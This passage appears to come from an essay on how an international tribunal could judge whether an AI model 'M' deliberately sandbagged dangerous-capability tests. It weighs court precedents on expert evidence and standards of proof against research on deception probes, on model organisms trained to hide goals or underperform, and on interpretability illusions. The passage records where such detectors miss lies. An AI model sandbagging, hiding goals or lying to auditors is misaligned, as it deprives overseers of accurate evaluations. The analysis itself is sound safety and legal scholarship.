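Cross-examination could be just as useful in M's case. It might reveal that the analysts tried five thresholds and reported one, or that they never tested the probe on a model that failed without an instruction. But it works by bringing out facts that one expert would rather not mention. Two candid experts who agree on what the analysts did may still disagree about whether the probe detects intent, and more questions are unlikely to help.

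After hearing the testimony, the Court accepted that JARPA II was, broadly, scientific research. It then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to Japan's stated aims, and it expected Japan, as the state that had issued the permits, to explain why they were. It refused to judge the merit of those aims or to say whether a different design would have been better.

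For example, one aim of Japan's whaling programme was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. To detect a yearly decline of 1.5%, starting from 90%, the researchers needed 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Australia accepted the formula. Japan used six years for minke whales and twelve for fin and humpback whales, even though a central aim was to study how the three species compete. It gave inconsistent reasons for the six-year period. According to the programme's plan, one measurement required at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year, but the targets were 50 of each. In the first seven seasons the whalers killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks.

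The Court said that Japan's lack of transparency did not prove that its choices had no scientific justification. But the evidence should have shown the judges why Japan needed so many whales, and for the most part it did not. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, a case summary from a network of environmental lawyers, records the Court's conclusion that the evidence did not establish that JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. The permits were therefore unlawful.

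Judge Owada dissented, partly because he thought that judging whether a research design is reasonable already means judging the science. He was partly right, since the Court examined the sample sizes in considerable detail. But a judge doesn't need expertise in marine biology to notice that a programme needs 131 whales and plans to take 50.

A tribunal could apply this technique to both the laboratory's tests of M and the probe. If the stated aim of the tests was to find out the most that M could do, the laboratory would have to explain why, for example, it had given M only one attempt at each question or had switched off tools that users would have. With the probe, a slightly higher threshold might reduce the reading from "most questions" to "a few". If the analysts had recorded no reason for choosing the lower threshold, the judges could suspect the analysts of starting from the result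 they wanted, as Australia said Japan had done with its 850 whales.

Neither inquiry would establish whether M had sandbagged, because a laboratory can run poor tests on an honest model and a carelessly built probe can give the right answer. The International Court of Justice also stressed that its test did not depend on the intentions of individual officials, whereas the rule against sandbagging depends on whether M underperformed deliberately. States that wanted to use the *Whaling* approach would do better to write a treaty that requires laboratories to test their models competently. A tribunal could then decide whether a laboratory had complied without deciding what M intended.

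### Experts whom the tribunal chooses

In 2016 the Court partly met the demands of the critics of *Pulp Mills* by seeking its own expert evidence in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The case concerned their maritime boundary and a stretch of coast at the mouth of the San Juan River, where a sandspit keeps changing length. In an order of 31 May the Court decided, on its own initiative, to obtain an expert opinion on the state of the coast, and in June it appointed two earth scientists. Devaney counts this among several steps in the right direction. The experts visited the area and answered the Court's questions, and both states commented on their report. In its 2018 judgment the Court relied on the experts' finding, which neither state had challenged, that a water channel no longer connected the river with a nearby lagoon.

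The experts could establish this by going to look. Their methods were also uncontroversial, so it mattered little which competent scientists the Court chose. Experts appointed in M's case could similarly rerun the test to confirm that the probe gives the reading the complaining state reported. But a researcher who builds probes and one who distrusts them might confirm the same reading and still give the judges opposite advice about whether the probe is valid, so the tribunal's choice of expert would influence the answer.

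The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more experience with this problem. Its dispute panels may seek advice from any individual or body they consider appropriate. According to Al-Khasawneh and Simma, a panel usually appoints three to six experts. The experts answer questions in writing, then discuss their answers with the panel and both parties at a joint meeting. One panel did this even though the parties had agreed it was unnecessary. The two judges admired the practice, particularly the meeting, because it lets a panel have the concepts behind a scientific argument explained.

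In 2008 the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, reversed a panel's main findings because of the experts the panel had chosen. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost a challenge from the United States and Canada, and then carried out new risk assessments to justify the ban. These disagreed with earlier evaluations of the same hormones by an international committee on food additives. In the second round of litigation, the panel consulted two scientists who had taken part in those evaluations. The Appellate Body held that this was unfair to the EU because the scientists would in effect be assessing criticism of their own work. After the reversal, it could not determine whether the ban was now lawful.

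A tribunal hearing M's case could easily make the same mistake, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have published on the disputed methods or worked for an AI company with an interest in the result. A treaty could reduce the problem by designating laboratories before any dispute arises, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Minority opinions among scientists

In the first round of the hormones litigation, the Appellate Body held in 1998 that a government may base a health measure on a minority scientific opinion if that opinion comes from qualified and respected scientists.

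The EU still lost because it had relied on general studies of the cancer risk from hormones, which did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated with hormones for growth. One of the panel's own experts, George Lucier, had estimated that the meat posed a small risk, but the Appellate Body found his opinion insufficient because it did not rest on studies of those residues. In M's case, published work on probes in other models, which failed because researchers had instructed them to, would be open to the same criticism.

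In the 2008 ruling, the Appellate Body clarified that a panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. Near the end of the *Whaling* hearings, Japan accepted a test in the same words.

This test suits a government that wants to take precautions. Suppose another state refused to let companies sell M within its borders, and the state where M was developed challenged the refusal as a trade barrier. The refusal might be justified if a respectable minority of researchers believed that the probe detects sandbagging. A finding of breach needs more support, because the tribunal would be declaring that the allegation is true. The accused state could produce respectable researchers who doubt the probe, and the tribunal would then have two coherent opinions and no way to choose between them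 under the WTO's test.

### The climate opinion and scientific consensus

The International Court of Justice mostly avoided a contest between experts in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. It relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the participating states accepted as the best available science. Scientists write these reports by reviewing thousands of published studies, and government representatives approve the main summaries line by line, so states would have found it awkward to dispute the basic science in court. The judges also met a group of IPCC authors before the hearings, and the Court announced the meeting publicly.

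The Court's task was also easier because an advisory opinion has no defendant, so the judges did not have to decide whether a particular country's emissions had caused a particular flood. That question would have been closer to the one about M.

No body assesses interpretability research the way the IPCC assesses climate science. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI as a whole. The panel could devote a chapter to interpretability, and a clear statement there that researchers do not yet trust probes to detect uninstructed sandbagging would help a tribunal a great deal. A chapter favourable to probes would help less, because the complaining state would still have to show that its own probe, with its own training texts and threshold, works on M.

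### How sure the tribunal has to be

Once a tribunal has decided how much weight to give the probe reading, it must decide whether the evidence as a whole proves the claim. The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In *Corfu Channel*, it accepted indirect evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state was responsible for genocide. It required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible.

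Greenwood inferred from the Bosnia judgment that less serious allegations need less proof. He thought that Argentina should have to prove its case in *Pulp Mills* only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not to be true. He added that a higher standard would make it almost impossible for any state to prove an environmental case. The majority never named a standard, and the phrases it used could describe one standard or three. In different parts of the judgment, the International Court of Justice said that Argentina had not "convincingly demonstrated" a point, that it had presented "no clear evidence", and that a fact was not established "to the satisfaction of the Court".

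Judge Higgins had already criticised this habit in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. She wrote that everyone agrees a graver charge needs stronger evidence, but that beyond this the Court gives the parties little idea of what will satisfy it. The vagueness has some merit, because the judges come from legal systems that describe proof in different ways, and a flexible standard lets them agree on a result.

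For M, the choice of standard could decide the case. Suppose the judges thought, before they heard about the probe, that there was a 25% chance that M had sandbagged, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that the probe's reading is five times as likely if M sandbagged as if it did not. The odds rise to

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 5 = \frac{5}{3},$$

or a probability of about 63%. The complaining state would win on the balance of probabilities and lose under any standard close to certainty. The Court has never attached a number to "fully conclusive", but if it meant 95%, the reading would have to be 57 times as likely under sandbagging.

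It is hard to predict which standard of proof a tribunal would choose. A charge that a state laboratory released a model that hid its ability to help build biological weapons is graver than a charge of polluting a river, which suggests a higher standard. But the complaining state would have great difficulty getting evidence, and Greenwood treated such difficulty as a reason for a lower standard.

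In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held that when a state has exclusive control of the territory where something happened, its opponent may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, although control alone does not shift the burden of proof. A tribunal could extend this reasoning to control of a model's weights. If the accused state refused to let inspectors run M again, the judges might infer that it expected a bad result, though they would have to consider other explanations, such as a wish to protect military or commercial secrets. They could draw this inference from the state's behaviour without deciding whether the probe works.

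## How often are probes for lying and hidden goals wrong?

A tribunal deciding whether the probe works on M will find that published error rates for such probes vary enormously. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested one type of probe on eight models that researchers had trained to hide something. With false alarms held to about 2%, the probe caught 94% of one model's lies and 5% of another's. The second model, which had been trained to fail maths questions on purpose, is the most like M of the eight.

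### How researchers train a probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe, which they took from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researchers start with about 200 short factual statements. They pair each statement with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The model doesn't write the statement. The researchers insert it as if the model had. They record the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the network's arithmetic, and leave out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the probe cannot see whether the statement turns out to be true. They average the rest into one list of numbers $h$ and fit

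$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one.

The model tells no lies in this training set. The probe learns to distinguish two instructions, and its developers hope that the same pattern appears when a model lies for other reasons. How well the probe detects those lies depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer, facts and tokens explained less than 3% each.

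Researchers usually report performance as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. With the standard instructions, the probe scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. It scored 0.518 on sandbagging, although the original paper had reported more than 0.96 with a different model. The best of the specialised instructions raised this to 0.657, but Natarajan and colleagues picked them after seeing the results. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.606, for a probe trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging in a small Llama model.

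Probes do very well when they are trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets under this condition. The regulator can't train such a probe for M because it would need examples of M sandbagging on its own initiative, and the parties disagree about whether any exist.

A probe trained on replies to instructions to deceive may also detect only the instruction. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples may have contained no deception, because the model had answered correctly despite being told to deceive. The probe gave these examples the same scores as the real lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter label, which counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question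 it otherwise gets right. M's analysts should at least have used this label and thrown out every question that M could not answer when it tried.

### Why AUROC is not an error rate

Raising a probe's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more lies. Researchers usually choose a tolerable false-positive rate, say 1%, run the probe on texts known to be honest, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it.

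AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, so it can be high even when the probe performs badly at the threshold that matters. This happens when most honest texts score far below the lies but a few score very high. Those few hardly affect the AUROC, but a threshold strict enough to flag almost no honest texts has to be set above nearly all of them, so it misses many lies.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning an Amazon purchase, under pressure to misreport what they had done. A language model judged each agent's report against the record of its actions. On runs by Google's Gemini models, a probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

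There were only 37 deceptive runs, so these percentages represent 7, 21 and 37 detected runs. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false positives per turn, so dividing 56.8% by 2% does not give a likelihood ratio. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would have about a 28% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

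Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and probed GLM's activations instead of Gemini's. Those activations can reflect only what is in the text, so they cannot show what Gemini represented internally. If the regulator did the same because it had no access to M's weights, it would have a sophisticated analysis of M's transcripts but no internal evidence about M.

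A threshold's false-positive rate can also change when the texts change. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a threshold that was meant to flag 10% of honest cases but flagged 18.67% of new ones (14 of 75). If the true rate were still 10%, chance would produce 14 or more flags about once in 60 tries. A small sample of honest cases also leaves the rate uncertain. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, an analyst needs at least 59 independent honest cases, even if none of them exceeds the threshold, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the analyst needs at least 299.

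Using more cases to set a probe's threshold doesn't help if they differ from the cases the probe will be used on. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studied detectors for prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training, found that thresholds set to give 5% false positives on a curated set of prompts did not give that rate on real users' prompts, and that the size of the set was not the reason. M's analysts trained their probe on ordinary questions and applied it to questions about biological weapons. If they also set the threshold on ordinary questions, the probe's false-positive rate on questions about biological weapons is unknown.

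A small error in setting the threshold can inflate a probe's reported detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the original code, which had been public along with the paper for more than a year. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored each response by averaging over its tokens, but their code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all responses. With the threshold set as their paper described, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

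### The AI Security Institute's test of trained lies

Cooney and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. The regulator could rely on the weak hope to justify a closer look at M, but it needs the strong one if the probe reading is its main proof that M failed deliberately.

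AISI first tested lies told on instruction, using 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 instructions to be honest and 64 that induced lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. They compared four detectors:

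- The Apollo probe follows the recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer. It needs no activations.
- A second language model reads the first one's written reasoning and judges whether it lied.

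All four did better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those are the models regulators worry about. But the models had still been instructed to lie.

The researchers then built model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that others can test detection methods on them. They wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected a model's responses under those instructions, and trained the model to respond the same way without them. This produced 13 organisms of seven types, based on two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is a woman. Another fails maths questions in English but answers them normally in any other language. Each discusses its hidden behaviour openly in its written reasoning but denies it in its reply.

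Performance dropped sharply. The table gives medians in pairs. The first figure is for instructed lies on the same base models, and the second is for the organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
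| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on the organisms. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm that each organism was lying.

The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, but its accuracy in classifying individual answers as lies or honest was close to chance. Its threshold was set using a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers and did not suit the model organisms. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a tribunal that saw no other figure would not know that the classifications were unreliable.

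Like the accuracy figures in *Semrau*, balanced accuracy does not show how the errors divide between missed lies and false alarms. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might catch 31% of lies and flag 1% of honest answers, which makes it 31 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest answer. Another detector with the same score might catch 80% of lies and flag 50% of honest answers, which makes it only 1.6 times as likely to flag a lie.

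The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. AISI tested them on the base model, which it had instructed, but not trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe was already at chance on this version, so it could not detect this kind of secret at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training the model to keep the secret probably caused that probe's decline. This is a problem for M's regulator, whose probe was trained only on instructed failures.

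### Does the model organism believe it is lying?

Under AISI's definition, a model lies only if it says something it believes to be false. A model trained to deny that it sandbags might believe the denial, or it might have learned to produce it by reflex. In either case, the experiment will count a probe's "honest" reading as an error even though the reading is correct.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms used in earlier studies and judged that none came with strong enough evidence of belief to test the strong hope. The makers of one set of sandbagging organisms had written that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many of the older organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. The ordinary version, which had not been trained to sandbag, gave false confessions in response to 3 of 11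 questions about sandbagging. The earlier successes and failures of lie detectors are therefore hard to interpret.

AISI tried to do better by testing its model organisms on tasks that depend on the hidden belief but don't mention it. For example, a French translation may need a feminine verb ending if the speaker is a woman. The gender organisms behaved as intended 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on the other. The maths organisms reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new maths questions.

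To test a probe on a model organism's lies, researchers need another way to prove that it is lying, and no study design completely removes this circularity. They therefore have to leave out models like M, whose written reasoning contains no sign of whether they are lying.

### FAR.AI's larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, thought that earlier probes had been too small and their training data too narrow. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A reader can usually tell from the transcript itself whether the final statement is false, for instance because an earlier message contradicts it. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. For the organisms, it has about 7.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 5,000 for a simple probe on one layer.

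They tested it on AISI's seven types of organism, using the versions based on the newer Qwen model, and on an eighth of their own called bird-labs. When business customers ask about graphics chips, bird-labs steers them towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. Their most quoted figure comes from a comparison in which bird-labs and another organism both deny having this goal, and only bird-labs is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the two transcripts have the same structure. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

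That result is impressive because nobody could do it from the visible text, but it describes only one organism. Across all eight, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies when the researchers set each organism's threshold so that at most 2% of its honest denials exceeded it. That 2% limit does not predict the false alarm rate on new answers, because the researchers set each threshold using the same honest answers they measured it on.

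A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This caught a median of 39% of the lies, and its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the probe's. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. The two methods differed on individual organisms. The probe caught 42% of the lies of an organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, while the simpler method caught 7%. The simpler method did much better on the organism that assumes its user is a woman.

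The probe's results on Bird-labs also depended heavily on context. The researchers had trained the model to pursue its goal only when a line in its instructions marked the user as a business customer. When that line said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in that role, might be said to "believe" it has no hidden goal. They accept that a probe may therefore find nothing in an audit if the auditor questions the model while the deceptive role is inactive. The same objection would apply to a clean reading on M.

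### What the two studies show together

Both groups tested probes on nearly the same model organisms and kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the secret. When Hollinsworth and colleagues matched AISI's design more closely, their probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The match was imperfect, since AISI averaged over two base models and asked partly different questions. Simple one-layer probes trained on the FAR.AI transcripts scored between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, so the larger network in the 0.94 probe explains between roughly half and all of the improvement.

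So AISI's poor results were partly due to its probes, since a larger probe can detect lies that come from training in the model's activations. The practical gain at a strict threshold is less obvious. Catching 40% of lies at 2% false positives is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, which is not far from Did-You-Lie's 0.65, though the two thresholds were set differently. AISI concluded that the strong hope was well out of reach for the methods it had tested. The FAR.AI results bring it closer for some organisms, but it remains out of reach for the rest.

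In the matched comparison, the larger probe did better than AISI's on every type of organism except the one that sandbags on maths (about 0.70 against 0.74). In FAR.AI's main test, it caught 13 of that organism's 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right not to flag the organism's denials, because the organism may not believe that it sandbags when asked without context. When they first gave it a maths question and it answered wrongly, the probe's AUROC for its later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

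This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the probe may have reacted partly to the wrong answer, because the lies in this test came after a deliberately wrong maths answer and the honest denials came after a question on another subject. The researchers had also accepted a statement in the organism's written reasoning, that it had been trained to underperform, as proof that its denial was a lie. If they can withdraw that label when the probe doesn't flag the denial, they can no longer measure how often the probe misses lies.

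Both studies are also limited because all of the organisms learned their secrets by imitating a model that was given written instructions to keep them. Cooney and colleagues warn that such organisms may still resemble a model following instructions, and that lying that arose at another stage of training could look different inside the model.

The best evidence on lies that no researcher planted comes from another FAR.AI test. Models from Chinese developers often state falsehoods about politically sensitive subjects. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the largest probe, using a threshold carried over from the training data, flagged at least 86% of the answers that a judge model had rated most deceptive and at most 4% of those it had rated fully truthful. This is a strong result, but these lies are easier to detect than the denials. True and false accounts of an event contain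 different words, so the probe may have responded to the content rather than to deception.

### From an alarm to a probability

To get from an alarm to the probability of a lie, a tribunal also needs the base rate, or prior, which is how probable the lie was before the reading. At 94% and 3%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is

$$\frac{0.94}{0.03} \approx 31.$$

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models like M sandbag. The probe flags about 9 of them, but also about 30 of the 990 honest models, so only 24% of the flagged models are sandbagging. If 10% of such models sandbagged instead, that figure would be 78%.

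The next table repeats the calculation for the median organism and for the maths organism, and adds what happens when the probe stays silent.

| FAR.AI result | Lies caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1% prior, after an alarm | 10% prior, after an alarm | 10% prior, after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-labs | 94% | 3% | 31 | 24% | 78% | 0.7% |
| Median of eight | 40% | 2% | 20 | 17% | 69% | 6% |
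| Maths sandbagger | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 2% | 22% | 10% |

At the median, an alarm is still fairly informative because false alarms are rare, but a clean reading has little value because the probe misses most lies. For the maths organism, the probe nearly always gives a clean reading, so a tribunal would learn almost nothing from one that a developer offered as proof of innocence.

No one knows the right prior for M. Nobody has counted how many released models sandbag, and AISI notes that researchers lack real examples of highly capable models that lie strategically about their goals. The parties would argue about the prior, and that argument could matter more than the probe, because the prior alone accounts for the gap between 24% and 78%.

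Repeated readings create another difficulty. If a probe has a 1% false-positive rate at each step and an honest model goes through 300 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

We should therefore expect the probe to flag a single answer in a long test even when the model is innocent. The regulator has a stronger case because the probe flagged most of M's answers, which would almost never happen if its errors were independent. But a probe's errors are rarely independent. All of M's questions were about dangerous capabilities. If the probe reacts to that subject, or to the caution that safety training attaches to it, it will flag most of the answers whether or not M is trying to answer correctly. Two hundred flagged answers may be only one piece of evidence, so multiplying by 31 for each one would be a serious mistake.

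### Is any of this a known error rate for M?

Under *Daubert*, the figures above count as known error rates only for the model organisms, questions and thresholds tested. M is a different model, and any sandbagging would have arisen from the pressures of its own development. The trial judge in *Semrau* called the real-life error rate unknown for much the same reason.

A probe's false positive rate can change greatly when only the model changes. In another FAR.AI test, models answered multiple-choice questions and then, after a hint, switched to an answer that they did not seem to believe. The researchers used the same rule to set the threshold for every model, aiming for 5% false positives. The largest probe flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers on most of the larger models, but on the two smallest models, it and a similar probe flagged 20% to 97%. Training can also change what a probe reads,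 so even a rate measured on an earlier version of M might not apply to the current one.

Most of the published rates are also for a different kind of error. In tests on model organisms, AISI and FAR.AI both measured how often probes confuse a false denial with a true one. Neither measured how often probes confuse honest inability with deliberate failure, which is the rate the regulator needs for its own probe.

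The regulator could at least estimate this false-positive rate on M itself. It could ask M several hundred hard questions on harmless subjects, which M has good reason to try to answer but still gets wrong, and count how many the probe flags. It could also include questions that M openly refuses and runs where the test software had a known bug. Questions close to biology would be the most useful, because they would show whether the subject itself triggers the probe.

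The miss rate is harder to measure because it requires copies of M that are known to sandbag. The regulator could train some, but they would raise the same doubts as AISI's organisms. The regulator's case depends less on the miss rate, however. If the probe flagged 1% of M's honest failures and caught only 30% of deliberate ones, an alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of 30. A developer relying on a clean reading would need to know the miss rate, which nobody can yet measure well.

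## How can a convincing internal explanation be false?

The regulator could show that its probe rarely flags M's honest failures and still be wrong about what the probe responds to. Researchers call a result an "interpretability illusion" when it passes the usual checks but does not describe what the model computes. These checks test whether a probe predicts well on new examples, whether a feature's label matches the texts that activate it, or whether an intervention changes the output as expected, and a result can pass any of them for the wrong reason.

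### Labels that fit one set of texts

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, could appear to encode a concept when they did not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability research, describes their finding.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show how a convincing explanation can be false, using an invented translation model. In its training sentences, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the Spanish output masculine, and it is active whenever a doctor appears. An auditor could label it "doctor" and conclude that the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias. She could equally well label it "male", in which case the neuron only passes on a gender already given in the sentence.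 Both labels fit every sentence in that dataset, so she needs sentences about female doctors and male nurses to determine which is right.

M's analysts have the same problem, since "deliberate failure" and "an instruction to fail" describe the probe's training examples equally well. The analysts could distinguish between the two by testing the probe on questions that mention failing on purpose while M is trying to answer correctly, such as a question about a pupil who deliberately fails an exam.

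An explanation can also fail when the format of the text changes. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found using chat-formatted text. The feature did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

A good prediction score does not rule out this kind of mistake. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained simple formulas to predict the properties that people associate with everyday concepts from BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the model processes them. On a dataset of 541 concepts, the formulas scored 0.25, close to the method's maximum of 0.27. When the researchers replaced each concept's true category with a random one, the score fell only to 0.23, but much of it would have survived anyway because they left all the other properties intact. Better evidence comes from a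 test in which they assigned properties at random, but as sparsely as in the real data. The formulas still scored 0.10, against 0.01 for pure noise. A substantial part of the original score may therefore have come from the structure of the dataset and not from anything BERT had learned about the concepts.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis included many statistical tests without correcting for how many there were. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of noise will produce about ten false positives.

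*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which the analyst replaces a model's weights with random numbers, so that it contains nothing learned, and runs the whole analysis again. Published studies using probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis have found plausible-looking results in such networks.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes on BERT's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. They did the same on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can detect a word like "dreadful"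 in a review.

The test behind this comparison is simple. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the real model, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the conventional 5% threshold.

A finding can also pass the test but turn out to be smaller than it first appeared. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. For comparison, this time they kept its trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Activations from the randomised layers explained about 38%, and those from the trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its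 later layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

This control would be informative for M because the words "fail on purpose" appear in half of the probe's training texts. Even in a copy of M with random weights, the activations would reflect those words. If probes trained on such copies separated the two sets of texts as well as the regulator's probe does, the probe's success on its training data would be no evidence that M represents an intention to fail. Passing the control would show only that M's training contributed something. The paper calls this a low bar and recommends further comparisons, such as with shuffled labels or partly trained versions of the model.

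### What steering shows about cause

Steering appears to avoid these problems because the analyst changes something and observes the result. Usually she adds a direction $v$ to the activations with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If M then fails questions that it otherwise answers correctly, adding $v$ caused those failures. But the dispute is about M's original test, when nobody added $v$. The analyst would still have to show that M's activations contained $v$ during that test and that M's later layers used it. She would also have to show that $v$ represents an intention to fail rather than confusion or caution.

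In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose, for example, that a number $a$ in M's activations is 1 when M is instructed to fail and −1 when it is instructed to try, but no later part of M uses it. Another number, $d$, is 0 in every ordinary run but would make M answer wrongly if it reached 1. When M fails on instruction, it does so through some other pathway.

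An analyst studies the combined direction $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$. It separates the two kinds of run perfectly, thanks to $a$. She then copies its value from a run with an instruction to fail into a run with an instruction to try. The value has to rise from $-1/\sqrt{2}$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$, and moving along the combined direction changes both numbers equally:

$$(a, d) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

Now $d$ is 1 and M answers wrongly. M has never failed this way by itself, even though the evidence looks excellent, because the direction predicts instructed failure and changing it also produces failure. The analyst could discover the mistake by changing $a$ and $d$ separately. Changing $a$ does nothing, and $d$ has an effect only at a value it never takes in ordinary runs.

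Removing a direction is often more informative than adding one, because it tests whether M depended on something already there. But if removing a component has no effect, M's developer could not rely on that as proof that the component played no part. If two components can each produce a behaviour alone, switching off either one changes nothing. Researchers have seen language models compensate like this and call it the "hydra effect".

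Lee and colleagues describe other problems with interventions on features. Many features affect several behaviours, and the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. If steering along M's supposed sandbagging direction also made its answers shorter and more apologetic, the "sandbagging" label would be doubtful.

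### Random directions and oversized pushes

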